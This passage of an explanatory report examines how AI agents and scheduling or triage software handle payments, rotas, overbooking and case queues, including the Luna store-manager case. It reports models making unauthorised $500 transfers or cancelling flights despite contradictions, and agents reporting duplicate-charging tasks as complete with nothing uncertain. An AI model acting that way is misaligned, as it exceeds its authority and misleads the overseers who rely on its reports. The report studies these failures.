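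Sharma assumed the costs, message delays and bank schedule instead of measuring them at a real merchant. Under all 45 combinations of costs that Sharma tried, the waiting rule still beat every program that didn't wait for confirmation. The full ranking of the programs was the same in only 20 of them, so the order in the middle depends heavily on the assumed costs.

### Language models mostly held back

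Sharma also ran three of Google's Gemini models on a smaller set of 86 episodes each. Gemini 3.6 Flash was exactly right in 93.0% of them, the same as the waiting rule, but its average loss was $13.99, compared with $6.30 for the rule. Gemini 3.1 Pro was exactly right in 87.2%, with a similar average loss. The smaller Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was exactly right in 64.0% and lost $82.83 on average.

The models took an irreversible action before the outcome existed in only 0.4% of episodes (one in 258). They used the direct check in nearly every episode. On the pairs, they erred towards caution, more often giving up profit on payment captures that settled than shipping goods against captures that failed.

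This evidence is encouraging but limited. All three models come from one company, and rate limits stopped two open-weight models from producing usable results. The instructions also stated that a submitted capture has no outcome until the processor produces one. They didn't say which tool to use or that waiting would help, but an agent at a real shop might not get even that hint.

Models do worse when they have to discover the reason for holding back. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on 263 pairs of tasks. In each pair, one version was safe to carry out and the other contained a reason to stop or ask. The best model handled both versions correctly in 59.5% of pairs. On average, the models were right 80.6% of the time when they should act and 59.1% when they shouldn't. Seven models cancelled a flight before noticing that the instructions for rebooking it contradicted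 each other. Two others made unauthorised $500 transfers after acknowledging that the tool for verifying them was missing. The study did not include the newest models in Li's test, such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, so the exact rates may be out of date.

Official-looking evidence can make this worse. According to a summary of Aggarwal (2026), *Calibrated Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act*, the rate at which 12 models committed to an answer on an unpredictable question rose from 6.5% to 54.0% as the evidence grew more elaborate. Invented market data was enough to raise the rate.

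A company that runs an agent several times and checks whether the runs agree may still miss a hasty decision, because the runs could all be wrong about the same payment. In *When Agents Commit Too Soon*, Mehta and Datta (2026) ran a Llama model ten times on each of 100 factual questions and compared its internal states partway through. When the states were more similar, the runs tended to vary less in length (a correlation of −0.35 between similarity and variation). But the states were about as similar on questions the model consistently got wrong as on those it got right. A prompt to commit to a strategy made the runs more alike than filler text of the same length did, but no more accurate.

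### Checking before trying again

One precaution against duplicates is to check whether a timed-out request worked before sending it again. Kalappurackal Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026), in *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*, built this check into the software around a small Gemini model. The software retries a request only if it doesn't find the intended result. In a simulated invoice task with frequent faults, the share of runs with duplicates fell from 76% to 20%. In a task that included sending a customer a welcome message, it fell from 72% to 20%.

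Checking helped more than retrying. In a separate run of the customer task, a version that checked but never retried succeeded about 80% of the time, compared with 72% for the version that did both and 58% for the agent that simply retried. The comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of checking, because the simple agent was instructed to retry without checking. The study also covers only one model and two tasks. Stronger models often check without help. In Li's test, a similar safeguard left Claude Opus 5.5's success rate unchanged at 77%.

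However many checks it makes, an agent cannot guarantee that an action happens exactly once if the original request may still be on its way. Li proves this by comparing two situations. In one, the request never takes effect. In the other, it takes effect δ seconds after the timeout. New actions take up to λ seconds to appear in the records. Suppose an agent always completes the task within T seconds in the first situation, so it must resend by then. If δ is greater than T + λ, the agent has seen the same things in both situations, so it resends in the second one too and the action happens twice.

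In the experiments, the six strongest models duplicated the action in 0.5% of episodes when only the confirmation was lost, but in 56% when the request was still on its way. Few of those duplicates were charges, because the simulated billing service accepted keys, while emails and support tickets had no such protection. When an action supported keys, the strongest models duplicated it in only 1.5% of the episodes where a faulty request still took effect.

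The connecting software can also retry requests without notifying the model. When it automatically resent failed requests without keys, the share of episodes in which everything happened exactly once fell from 72% to 50%. According to Stripe's *Advanced error handling*, Stripe's software can attach a key to each automatic retry, which avoids this problem for Stripe payments.

Duplicate charges are hard to find afterwards. In Li's test, the agent reported the task as completed in 90% of the episodes with a duplicate, and in 80% it also listed nothing as uncertain. A manager who read only those reports would have no reason to look for a second charge.

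### What waiting costs

Waiting works well when the maximum delay of a request is known. When the delay was fixed at 90 seconds, Li's agents avoided duplicates in 99% of episodes if the software made them wait two minutes before checking. When delays ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, they avoided duplicates in only 84% of episodes even with a one-hour wait, and the average task took about 50 simulated minutes. Software that attached keys to every request reached 94% in a minute and a half.

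Idempotency keys make it safe to retry a payment but don't speed up settlement. Some of Sharma's orders have to ship before their payments are final. The rule that waits for final payment never handles these orders exactly right and loses an average of $245.16 on each, mostly in missed sales.

Whether to ship before a capture settles depends on how likely it is to settle. On the $1,000 order, if the capture settles, shipping early leaves the shop $425 better off than keeping the money and not shipping, but $600 worse off if it fails. Shipping early is therefore better on average only if the chance of settlement is above about 59%. In the benchmark, the early shipper and a program that gives up after one check are each exactly right on 50% of these late captures, so about half of them seem to settle. At those odds, the shop does better on average by not shipping early.

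A payment system could also let money move before the payment is final but keep the transfer reversible. *RAILS* (2026), a proposal for settling transactions between agents, would treat a settlement as provisional until the evidence is strong enough, confidence is high enough, any conflict between verifiers is resolved and the time for appeals has passed. Reversal could work for money that stays in an account, but it can't bring back goods that have left the warehouse or wages that someone has spent.

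When wages or benefits are delayed, much of the harm falls on the person waiting for the money, and Sharma's formula has no term for that harm. Suppose an agent sends a worker's wages on Friday afternoon and gets no confirmation. If it waits until Monday and finds that the transfer failed, the employer still has its money, but the worker has gone a weekend without pay. If a benefit payment is delayed in the same way, a claimant with no savings may have to borrow money for food.

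If the payment system accepts keys, the agent can safely resend the payment at once with Friday's key, but doing so on Monday may not be safe. In the older version of its interface, Stripe can delete keys once they are 24 hours old, and it then treats a repeated key as a new request. An agent that tries again on Monday should first look up the Friday payment. If its status is still unknown, the employer could pay the worker an advance by another route, since the employer can usually cope with a temporary double payment more easily than the worker can with a missing one.

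## Scheduling shifts and appointments

An employer that pays a worker twice can ask for the money back, but it can't return a day the worker kept free for a cancelled shift. A schedule commits people's time in advance based on a forecast. When the forecast is wrong, someone loses out, often the worker or the patient, even if the scheduling software works as intended.

### From forecast to timetable

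Shops and clinics build schedules in much the same way. Software or a manager forecasts how many customers will come on Friday, or how likely each patient is to miss an appointment. The scheduler then assigns people to slots, publishes the schedule and revises it as circumstances change.

A hypothetical café needs one member of staff for every 20 customers an hour. The forecast for Friday lunchtime is 80 customers an hour, so the program has to schedule four people. It leaves out anyone who is on leave or can't work Fridays, picks the cheapest combination of the rest, and publishes the rota on Monday. On Thursday the weather forecast changes to heavy rain, so the program cuts the staff to three and somebody loses a shift.

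Any of these steps can go wrong. Last Friday's street festival may have inflated the forecast. A worker's leave may be recorded in an email but not in the leave calendar, so the program assigns someone who is abroad. If the rota fails to reach one worker, the system lists four people but only three turn up. The rota is the official record of who is working, so a manager who sees a name in every slot has no reason to look for a replacement.

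Revisions can also affect people who have nothing to do with the agent. For example, moving one person up a waiting list pushes someone else down. The Next Web's *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (2026) mentions an agent in Australia that removed a person from a gym's waiting list because the booking software allowed it. An ordinary permission check shows only whether the agent may edit the list, not whether the person affected agreed.

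### The price of a cancelled shift

Scheduling programs typically compare possible schedules by calculating a cost for each one. Anything their designers leave out of that calculation counts as free.

Suppose the café pays $15 an hour, the Friday shift lasts six hours, and there is a 50% chance the café will need a fourth worker. Guaranteeing that worker the shift costs $90. Keeping the worker on call costs $45 on average, because the café pays only if the day is busy.

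The worker has to book childcare in advance for $40. With a guaranteed shift, she has $50 left after childcare. On call, she has $50 left on a busy Friday and loses $40 on a quiet one, an average of $5. On average, the café saves the $45 that the worker loses. The on-call arrangement moves the risk of a quiet Friday from the café to the worker without reducing it.

A program that counts only wages will always choose the on-call shift. If the café had to pay half the wages for a cancelled shift, as some local laws require, its average saving would fall to $22.50.

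Better forecasts don't necessarily help workers. A forecast made on Thursday is usually more accurate than one made on Monday for the same shift, so a program that keeps updating the rota can cut the employer's wage bill further by changing workers' plans at shorter notice.

### Two patients in one slot

Clinics face a similar problem when patients miss appointments and leave a doctor with nothing to do. Many clinics overbook, giving two patients the same slot and hoping that only one will come.

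Suppose two patients each have a 40% predicted chance of missing a half-hour appointment, and one patient's absence doesn't affect the other's. The clinic books both for 10:00.

| Who comes | Chance | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% | One patient waits half an hour |
| Only one | 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 48% | Nobody waits |
| Neither | 0.4 × 0.4 = 16% | The doctor is idle |

Double-booking helps the clinic by cutting the doctor's idle time from 40% to 16%. But when one patient attends, there is a 60% chance that the other patient booked for that slot does too. If each is equally likely to go first, the average wait for a patient who attends is 0.6 × ½ × 30, or 9 minutes.

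If two patients each have a 10% chance of absence, both will come 81% of the time, so booking them into the same slot would work badly. The program therefore pairs patients who have a high predicted chance of absence and gives the others their own slots. Two people who arrive equally punctually can wait for different lengths of time because of the program's predictions.

The prediction may also be based on a wrong entry. If a clinic cancels an appointment and a clerk records it as "did not attend", the patient looks less reliable and is more likely to be double-booked next time. If she then gives up waiting and goes home, the clinic may record a second missed appointment.

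### Longer waits for Black patients

Samorani, Harris and colleagues (2019), in *Overbooked and Overlooked*, examined what overbooking does to different racial groups. They used data from a large specialty clinic whose Black patients were more likely to miss appointments than its other patients. Scheduling systems of the usual kind predict each patient's risk of absence and then look for the timetable with the lowest cost:

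schedule cost = *a* × patients' total waiting time + *b* × doctor's idle time + *c* × doctor's overtime

The weights *a*, *b* and *c* set how much each kind of lost time counts. With the best existing scheduling methods, Black patients in the clinic's data waited about 30% longer than other patients.

This happened even though the formula includes patients' waiting time, because it adds up the minutes regardless of who waits. Suppose a clinic has 20 Black patients and 80 others. In one timetable, the Black patients wait 13 minutes on average and the others wait 10, for a total of 1,060 minutes. In a second, everyone waits 10.8 minutes, for a total of 1,080. If the doctor's time is the same in both, the first timetable scores better under the usual formula because its total wait is 20 minutes shorter.

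Samorani and colleagues replaced the total with the waiting time of the racial group that would wait longest. In the invented example, the program would then compare 13 minutes with 10.8 and choose the second timetable. On the researchers' data, this "race-aware" objective removed the gap at a schedule cost similar to the existing method's. In *New Research Shows How to Overcome Racial Bias in Healthcare Systems* (2021), a press release from INFORMS, the association that publishes the journal, Samorani says slightly more cautiously that the change nearly eradicates the disparity.

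The researchers also tried methods that ignored race, but none was both fair and efficient. Harris's comments in the press release suggest why. Some Black patients miss appointments because they have trouble with transport, and a program without information about race can still give them worse slots because of those missed appointments.

Harris calls the race-aware method a "win-win-win", which is a little overstated. If Black patients leave the overbooked slots, other patients probably have to take some of them. In the invented example, the other 80 patients each wait 0.8 minutes longer, which seems a small drawback compared with the benefit of removing a three-minute gap. A clinic would also have to use patients' race when it sets appointments, which some clinics may be unwilling or legally unable to do.

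The 30% figure comes from one clinic's data, though the press release attributes it to research studies and applies it to healthcare in general. The gap at other clinics would depend on how much the groups' attendance differs and how heavily the clinic overbooks. The researchers tested their objective on simulated and real-world data, which is weaker evidence than a trial in a working clinic.

### Short notice and steadier hours

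The broadest evidence on shift workers comes from the Shift Project, Daniel Schneider and Kristen Harknett's survey of hourly workers at large US retail and food chains. Roughly two-thirds of the workers had less than two weeks' notice of their schedules, and about one in seven had at least one shift canceled in the previous month.

*Consequences of Routine Work-Schedule Instability for Worker Health and Well-Being* (Schneider and Harknett, 2019) found that workers with unstable schedules reported more psychological distress, worse sleep and less happiness. These problems were much more closely associated with unstable schedules than with low wages. Money troubles accounted for part of the link, but conflict between work and the rest of life accounted for more. An employer that makes up a worker's lost pay at the end of the month would therefore undo only some of the harm.

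The survey can't establish how much of this the schedules caused. Respondents came through social media advertisements, so workers with a grievance may have been more likely to answer. People who already slept badly may also have ended up in the jobs with the worst hours.

An experiment at the clothing chain Gap avoids the second problem. Joan Williams, Susan Lambert, Saravanan Kesavan and their colleagues ran it in 28 stores around San Francisco and Chicago for 35 weeks in 2015 and 2016. They randomly chose 19 stores to change their scheduling and kept nine for comparison. Managers in the 19 stores aimed for shifts that started and ended at consistent times, and gave more staff the same shifts each week. Some part-time workers got a loose guarantee of at least 20 hours a week, and staff could swap shifts through an app.

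In *Doing Well by Doing Good* (2022), Kesavan, Lambert, Williams and Pendem report that the package raised sales by 3.3%, cut hours of labour by 1.8% and raised sales per hour worked by 5.1%. The team's first report, in 2018, gave a larger increase of 7% in median sales. The later estimate is safer to use because it compares all the stores by the group they were assigned to, regardless of how well their managers carried out the changes. The team also found that workers' sleep quality improved by about 6 to 8%.

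All 28 stores, including those in the comparison group, had already moved to two weeks' notice and stopped using on-call shifts. The experiment therefore measures the effect of making hours steadier for people who already had reasonable notice, not the effect of those two changes.

The results also suggest that a program designed to minimise wages can work against the employer's interests. Gap stores with steadier rotas sold more with slightly less labour, whereas the café's calculation assumed that a worker sells as much on an unpredictable rota as on a steady one.

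### What the software is responsible for

Much of the instability in schedules at Gap came from its headquarters, which changed promotions late, sent stores inaccurate information about deliveries and arranged visits by executives. Better scheduling software would not have prevented any of these problems. Employers also decide how much notice to give, whether to use on-call shifts and how many hours a store can pay for.

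Software produces the forecast and assigns people within those rules. It also makes the rota easy to revise. A manager who has to phone five people to save one shift may not bother, but a program can rebuild the whole rota in seconds and send out the changes.

Engineers write the formula in Samorani and colleagues' study, but the clinic has to decide whether ten minutes of a doctor's time matters more than ten minutes of a patient's. If nobody at the clinic decides, the formula uses the engineers' default.

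Employers also set the rules on attendance. Fortune (2026) reports that Target, Walmart and Amazon have introduced points-based systems for lateness and absence. Suppose the café's program moves a shift from ten to nine, the message doesn't arrive, and the worker comes at ten. The software caused the missed message, but she is given points because the employer chose to penalise lateness automatically. A manager who asked what had happened could cancel them.

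### Luna's missing rota

A single language-model agent can write the attendance policy, draw up the rota and judge the people who break the rules. The fullest public account of an agent doing all three concerns Luna, which manages Andon Market, a small shop in San Francisco. Andon Labs, a startup that tests agents by having them run real businesses, opened the shop in April 2026. It gave Luna $100,000, a corporate card and internet access, and told it to make a profit.

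The AI agent Luna chose the stock, set the opening hours and hired the staff. *On Running a Real Business*, a post by Luna, lists hiring and scheduling among the things Luna controls. Luna could change the staff schedule without asking anyone first. Andon Labs formally employs the workers and guarantees their pay.

The shop had no staff the day after it opened. The Next Web reports that Luna had lost the rota and emailed every employee to ask whether someone could come in. Moneywise says Luna forgot to schedule anyone for the second day. IBTimes UK's *AI Boss Fires Employee for Being Late 17 Out of 23 Shifts* places the failure at the opening, but the other two accounts are more specific. Luna also booked a technician and an Andon Labs staff member to be at the shop early on a Sunday, when the staff member wasn't due to work.

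These mistakes disturbed the workers but probably didn't reduce their wages, because their pay was guaranteed. At an ordinary shop that pays by the hour, an employee the agent failed to schedule would lose a day's income and might never learn that they should have had a shift.

Customers couldn't always buy things even when an employee was on shift. Two visitors from the psychiatry division of a Boston hospital tried to buy mugs in June, according to The Next Web. Customers had to order from Luna by phone, but Luna was offline, and nobody had authorised the employee in the shop to take payment. The purchase took about two weeks of emails, and the mugs arrived broken.

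### Seventeen late arrivals

Luna's best-known failure concerns an employee who arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had written a staff handbook six days before hiring, but then lost track of it. According to TechFeed, a Japanese site that summarised a report by The Decoder, the handbook set a formal warning for three unexcused late arrivals within 30 days and dismissal for further lateness.

IBTimes UK reports Andon Labs' explanation that information sometimes drops out of the agent's working context, the text available to the model at any one time. Lobstar Wilde lost track of its token balance in a similar way. News Anyway's *Luna AI Firing Decision Exposes the Passivity Problem at AI-Run Stores* (2026) reports that Andon Labs also has a monitoring system that compares Luna's behaviour with the company's instructions and alerts staff to violations. Luna had written the attendance rule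 itself, so the monitor may have had no company instruction to compare the lateness with.

Accounts of the case give several different counts of late arrivals, but they can be reconciled:

| Figure | What it appears to count |
|---|---|
| 17 of 23 | Shifts for which the dismissed employee was late |
| 6 | Late arrivals by that employee that Luna formally logged |
| 11 | Late arrivals by that employee that Luna let pass |
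| 27 | Late arrivals by all staff that Luna answered with "no worries" |

The figure of 27 is the least certain. It comes from LobsterBlog's *The Leniency Was the Leash* (2026), a commentary that refers to every late employee, so the number probably covers the whole staff. It can't be the total for the dismissed employee, who had worked only 23 shifts.

The gap between 17 and six late arrivals could have changed what the handbook required. The employee worked at the shop for at most about four months, from its opening in April to a dismissal no later than July. That period fits into five blocks of 30 days, so 17 late arrivals would put at least four in one block. If they were unexcused, the employee was due a warning. But six could be spread out so that no 30-day period contained three, so even a program that applied the handbook perfectly might have found no breach in Luna's log.

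### A dismissal with human help

A member of Andon Labs' staff, not Luna, raised the problem by asking Luna to search its memory for its own policies and review the employee's record. According to Scottish Legal News' *And finally… misanthropic*, Luna first recommended a formal warning. The staff member then told it that the employee had already had warnings, and after further prompting Luna agreed to dismissal. Business2Community's *AI-Informed Dismissal* adds that the warnings had come up in offline conversations, and that the staff member asked whether the employee was still a good fit. People at Andon Labs reviewed the recommendation and carried it out.

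It isn't clear how firmly Luna had warned the employee. The Next Web reports that Luna gave progressive warnings and arranged extra training for months, but according to TechFeed it said nothing about 11 of the 17 late arrivals. Luna may have reminded the employee about punctuality without issuing the formal warning that the handbook called for. That would also explain its first recommendation, because a formal warning was the next step under its own rules.

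Dismissal became the next step only when a person gave Luna information that it had no record to check against, so Luna couldn't have corrected the information if it had been wrong. Besides lateness, TechFeed lists complaints about personal snacks bought on the company card, ignored instructions and unauthorised absences from the shop floor.

Andon Labs announced the case as the first known time an AI boss had fired a human employee. It also conceded in its blog post, quoted in The Star's *A real-life Terminator* (2026), that "we had to remind her to act". In the terms used for payments, the dismissal was a staged action, and people shaped the recommendation before they approved it. An earlier Fortune article (2026) reports that co-founder Lukas Petersson has described the company's businesses as having no human "decision-makers", but that description doesn't fit this decision.

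The company also replayed the scenario with seven leading models. According to its announcement, which appears in NDTV's *For The First Time, AI Boss Fires Human Employee At US Store*, most would have done the same as Luna, which was running on Claude Opus 4.8 at the time. If the replay included the staff member's prompts, it shows how models respond once someone has pointed out the problem, but not whether they would have noticed it without help.

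Nearly all of this evidence comes from Andon Labs, which benefits from the attention. *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human* (Barmann, 2026) suggests that the shop has no clear purpose beyond marketing the startup. But one of the remaining workers confirmed the dismissal to Pirate Wires. The company has also published details that make its agent look worse, which gives some reason to trust the basic sequence of events.

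### Lenient, but not always

Luna's mistakes about attendance mostly favoured the worker. Petersson said a human boss would probably have fired the employee much sooner. In July, after the dismissal, another employee told Luna to expect a half-hour delay, then went silent and opened the shop 91 minutes late. According to News Anyway, Luna replied "no stress, get here safe" and logged the incident as "no issue".

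Memory loss alone doesn't explain that response. By then Luna was running on a newer model, Claude Fable 5, and a manager doesn't need a handbook to know that opening a shop 91 minutes late is a problem. Luna may be too agreeable in individual conversations. A kind reply to one late worker is reasonable, but the pattern appears only when someone adds up the incidents.

This kind of leniency can hurt the person it seems to help. An employee who keeps hearing "no worries" may reasonably conclude that lateness is acceptable. If the agent later finds the handbook and applies it to the whole record, the employee loses their job over conduct the agent had accepted. A formal warning after the third late arrival would have been harsher at the time, but it would have given the employee a chance to change.

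Luna was stricter about phone use. SUCCESS reports that Luna updated the handbook after seeing an employee on the security cameras checking a phone during a quiet hour. Luna also paid women $2 an hour less than a man it had hired. It had hired only three people before the dismissal, too few to show a general bias, and the difference might reflect experience or duties. Still, the difference would come to $60 a week for a woman working 30 hours.

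## Deciding whose case is handled first

Someone waiting for a specialist to read their scan, or for a benefits office to open their letter, has a place in a queue but no set time. The software that orders the queue determines how long each person waits. Staff have limited hours, so when the software moves one case forward, every case it overtakes waits longer.

Suppose a radiologist has twelve medical scans to read, at ten minutes each, and a program moves the last scan to the front. That patient's wait falls by 110 minutes, and the other eleven patients each wait ten minutes longer. The change is worthwhile if the twelfth patient has bleeding in the brain and the others are healthy. If one of the eleven also has a bleed that the program missed, that patient waits ten minutes longer, and another ten each time the program moves a newly arrived scan ahead of theirs.

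The radiologist still reads all twelve scans. Someone who checked the reports afterwards might find them all correct, because the harm comes from when the radiologist wrote them.

### Calculating who waits

Thompson, Levine and colleagues (2024), in *Applying queueing theory to evaluate wait-time-savings of triage algorithms*, show how to calculate these delays. They work at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical software, and they studied programs that check each new scan for one urgent condition, such as a stroke, and move suspected cases up the list. Their model needs six main numbers:

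- The arrival rate, λ, is how many scans come in per hour. They come at random, so several may arrive together.
- The reading rate, μ, is how many scans one radiologist can read per hour.
- Traffic intensity, ρ, is the share of the radiologists' capacity that the incoming work takes up. With N radiologists, ρ = λ / (μN).
- Prevalence, π, is the share of scans that show the urgent condition.
- Sensitivity, Se, is another name for recall, the share of urgent scans that the program flags.
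- Specificity, Sp, is the share of non-urgent scans that the program correctly leaves unflagged.

The model also allows for emergency interruptions, such as a doctor's request to have one scan read immediately. These come first, followed by flagged scans and then unflagged ones. If a flagged scan arrives while the radiologist is reading an unflagged one, the radiologist puts the unflagged scan aside and returns to it later. Queueing theorists call this a preemptive-resume rule. The time a scan spends set aside counts as part of its wait.

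This example uses the standard formula for preemptive priority to model a hypothetical clinic with one radiologist and no emergency interruptions. Readings take ten minutes on average, so the radiologist can read six scans an hour. An average of 4.8 scans arrive each hour, which makes the load 80%. One scan in ten is urgent, and the program identifies urgent scans with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity.

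The program flags this share of all scans:

π × Se + (1 − π) × (1 − Sp) = 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 18%

Flagged scans therefore take up 18% of the 80% load, or 14.4% of the radiologist's time. Calling that ρ₊ and the average reading time s, the average waits are:

- in order of arrival: s × ρ / (1 − ρ) = 10 × 0.8 / 0.2 = 40 minutes
- flagged scans: s × ρ₊ / (1 − ρ₊) = 10 × 0.144 / 0.856 ≈ 2 minutes
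- unflagged scans: s / ((1 − ρ₊)(1 − ρ)) − s = 10 / (0.856 × 0.2) − 10 ≈ 48 minutes

A flagged scan waits only for other flagged scans, so its patient has the radiologist almost to themselves. An unflagged scan waits for everything.

| Out of 1,000 scans | Number | Average wait in order of arrival | Average wait with the program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urgent and flagged | 90 | 40 minutes | 2 minutes |
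| Urgent but missed | 10 | 40 minutes | 48 minutes |
| Not urgent but flagged | 90 | 40 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Not urgent and unflagged | 810 | 40 minutes | 48 minutes |

The average wait over all 1,000 scans is still 40 minutes, because the program hasn't added any reading time. It has moved the waiting from some patients to others. Most urgent patients wait much less, while the ten it missed wait eight minutes longer than they would have without it.

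Thompson and colleagues judge a program by the average wait of all urgent patients, including those the program misses. In this clinic, that average falls from 40 minutes to about 6. The average is a sensible measure of overall benefit, but like the total waiting time in the overbooked clinic, it can improve even when a few patients are worse off.

Real programs are about as accurate as the invented one. Across 82 programs that the FDA had cleared, Thompson and colleagues found an average sensitivity of 95% and an average specificity of 89%. In their model, a program with those averages saves urgent patients about 36 minutes on average at an 80% load.

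### Why a busy clinic has more to lose

If 5.7 scans an hour arrive instead of 4.8, the load rises to 95% and the average wait when scans are handled in order of arrival rises to 190 minutes. With the program, flagged scans still wait about 2 minutes, but unflagged ones wait about 231. A patient the program misses therefore waits 41 minutes longer than without it, compared with 8 minutes longer at the lower arrival rate. Thompson and colleagues find the largest time savings in busy, short-staffed clinics, where a miss also adds the most delay.

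Such delays can leave stroke patients with more disability. Thompson and colleagues cite trial data in which 3.9% of patients had less disability for every 15 minutes sooner that treatment began, and they assume the effect grows in proportion over longer times. By the same rough method, a 41-minute delay would leave about 11 in every 100 missed patients with more disability.

Making the program flag more readily catches more urgent scans but can make urgent patients wait longer on average. Suppose the 80% clinic adjusts its program to catch 98% of urgent scans, and specificity falls to 50%. The program now misses two urgent scans in 100, but it flags more than half of all scans. Flagged scans wait about 8 minutes and missed urgent scans about 79, so the average wait for urgent patients rises from 6 minutes to 9. If the program flagged every scan, the clinic would be handling them in order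 of arrival again, as it did at the start.

Baltruschat, Steinmeister and colleagues (2020), in *Smart chest X-ray worklist prioritization using artificial intelligence*, found a similar pattern in a simulation of about a million chest X-rays, based on timings from a university hospital in Hamburg. The table gives the time to a finished report for patients with a collapsed lung, the most urgent of the eight findings.

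| How the list was ordered | Average | Longest |
|---|---|---|
| In order of arrival | 80 minutes | 890 minutes |
| By a program that missed 18% of collapsed lungs | 36 minutes | 1,178 minutes |
| By a program that missed 5%, with more false alarms | 37 minutes | 1,293 minutes |
| By the program that missed 18%, with a maximum wait | 39 minutes | 979 minutes |
| By a perfect program | 30 minutes | 320 minutes |

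Ranking more than halved the average wait but added almost five hours to the longest wait, and missing fewer cases made the longest wait slightly longer. The maximum-wait rule was more useful. It moved an X-ray to the front of the list after a set time, regardless of the program's result. This added about three minutes to the average wait and cut the longest wait by more than three hours. A hospital can apply this rule without knowing which cases its program has missed.

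The simulated radiologist cleared the whole list once every 24 hours, so no X-ray could wait several days. In a hospital with a standing backlog, an X-ray could wait that long unless the hospital sets a maximum wait.

Thompson and colleagues' model also makes some generous assumptions. It assumes that radiologists interrupt the scan they are reading to open a flagged one, but some prefer to finish first. In the invented clinic at 80% load, finishing first would raise the average wait for flagged scans from 2 minutes to about 9. More seriously, the model treats only the condition the program looks for as urgent. Even a stroke program that works perfectly doesn't flag a patient with a collapsed lung, and it moves suspected strokes ahead of that patient. Thompson and colleagues say that when a queue contains several urgent conditions, an evaluation should also count the delay to the other patients.

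### What happened in radiology departments

Some programs reorder the radiologist's list of scans, while others only send a notification. A review of 38 studies by Momin and colleagues, cited in *Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow* (Yi, Chen and colleagues, 2026), found that reordering cut the time to a finished report by 43.7%, compared with 7.6% for notifications. A notification helps only if the radiologist stops other work to find the scan, whereas reordering makes it the next one to open.

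Results at one hospital in Dallas are consistent with this. Health Imaging reports that pop-up alerts about possible bleeding in the brain had no effect on waits, but reordering the list reduced them from 15.75 minutes per scan to 12.01. *Artificial Intelligence Across the Radiology Workflow*, a 2026 review, describes another deployment in which the median time to detect a bleed fell from 512 minutes to 19. The queueing model helps explain how both results can be right, since a patient who would have waited 16 minutes has little to gain from moving ahead of others.

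Yi and colleagues warn that nearly all the evidence in their review comes from single hospitals and past records. *Impact of AI-Triaged Worklists and AI-Assisted Report Generation on Radiology Turnaround Times* (Sridharan, Png and colleagues, 2026) instead describes a prospective study, meaning one planned in advance, at Changi General Hospital in Singapore. Eight radiologists reported 1,054 chest X-rays in order of arrival. After a break of at least four weeks, they reported the same X-rays again with a program that put the most urgent ones first and drafted the reports. The median time to a finished report fell from 676 minutes to 56. For critical X-rays, it fell from 563 minutes to 19.

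Reordering can't explain most of that improvement. The program moved normal X-rays to the back of the list, but their median time still fell from 672 minutes to 64. Faster reporting explains part of the drop. The median time a radiologist spent on each X-ray fell from two minutes to about half a minute, which shortened the wait for X-rays further down the list. The best evidence for the effect of ranking is that critical X-rays took 19 minutes in the second round while normal ones took 64. In the first round, the categories didn't differ significantly.

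The design limits what the study can show about patients. It didn't measure whether anyone got treatment sooner, and Sridharan and colleagues measured time from when a radiologist began a reporting session, not from when the patient had the X-ray. The radiologists had seen every image before, and they had to use the drafting tool. Only 28 X-rays were critical. The program also appears to have assigned the urgency categories itself. If so, a critical X-ray that it missed would count as less urgent, and its delay wouldn't affect the result for critical cases.

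In *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway*, Woznitza, Smith and colleagues (2026) followed patients beyond the X-ray report. Their randomised trial covered 93,326 chest X-rays from five National Health Service (NHS) hospital groups in England. On randomly chosen days, a program marked abnormal X-rays for immediate reporting. On the other days, staff could see the program's findings, but it didn't prioritise any X-rays.

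The median time to a report fell from 47 hours to 34. But the median time to a CT scan, which is more detailed and usually follows a suspicious X-ray, was 53 days in both groups. The median time to a lung cancer diagnosis was 44 days with prioritisation and 46 without, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The program moved patients up the queue for an X-ray report, but they then had to wait for a CT. In April 2025, the median wait for a chest CT in England was 15 days, so getting the report 13 hours earlier made little difference. In a smaller study by some of the same researchers, staff reported X-rays immediately and sent patients with suspicious ones for a CT the same day. That cut the median time to diagnosis from 63 days to 32. Woznitza and colleagues conclude that hospitals shouldn't use this kind of software to reorder chest X-rays from family doctors.

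Their trial is the strongest evidence here because it was large, randomised and measured something that matters to patients. It may not apply to strokes, where treatment can follow soon after the scan. In one group of stroke patients in the 2026 review, detection software was associated with starting the procedure to reopen a blocked artery 23 minutes sooner after arrival at hospital.

### Staff miss urgent cases too

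Most of these comparisons assume that staff would otherwise handle cases in order of arrival. Many departments already sort cases by hand, and people also misclassify urgent ones.

Aslam, Phillips and colleagues (2026) examined 848 stomach biopsies (small tissue samples) from three health boards in Wales in *Artificial Intelligence-Based Triage and Diagnostic Support for Gastric Biopsies*. Forty showed cancer, and staff had put 34 of those in the urgent queue and six in the routine one. The target for reporting urgent biopsies suspicious for cancer is 7 to 10 working days, but routine ones take 15 to 30 on average and can take more than 50 when demand is high. A pathologist had signed off one routine case as a benign ulcer, but the AI program flagged it and further tests confirmed cancer.

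The program flagged all 40 cancers and raised false alarms in 39 of the 848 cases. Forty cancers are too few to show that it never misses one, and the study's margin of error allows for a sensitivity as low as 91%. Aslam and colleagues only simulated the reordering, and several of them work for Ibex, which makes the program. The six cancers in the routine queue are firmer evidence, because the existing system had actually put them there.

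A hospital could keep the benefit and limit the risk by letting the program move cases from the routine queue to the urgent one but never the other way. A cancer that staff had marked urgent would then stay in the urgent queue even if the program missed it, though cases the program had added might still be handled first.

### A red flag on a benefit claimant's message

Benefit offices have to find urgent cases in written messages. People who claim Universal Credit, the UK's main benefit for people of working age, write to their case managers through an online journal. The Department for Work and Pensions, which pays the benefit, uses a program to screen about 2 million of these messages a month for signs that someone may be at risk of harm, according to *Urgent Journal Messages*, the department's public record of the tool.

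The program is much simpler than a language model. It searches each message for particular words and phrases, gives each one a weight, and uses the weights to calculate the probability that the message is urgent. If the probability is above a threshold, the message appears in red on the case manager's dashboard. Specialist staff used to add these flags by hand, which took more than 24 hours.

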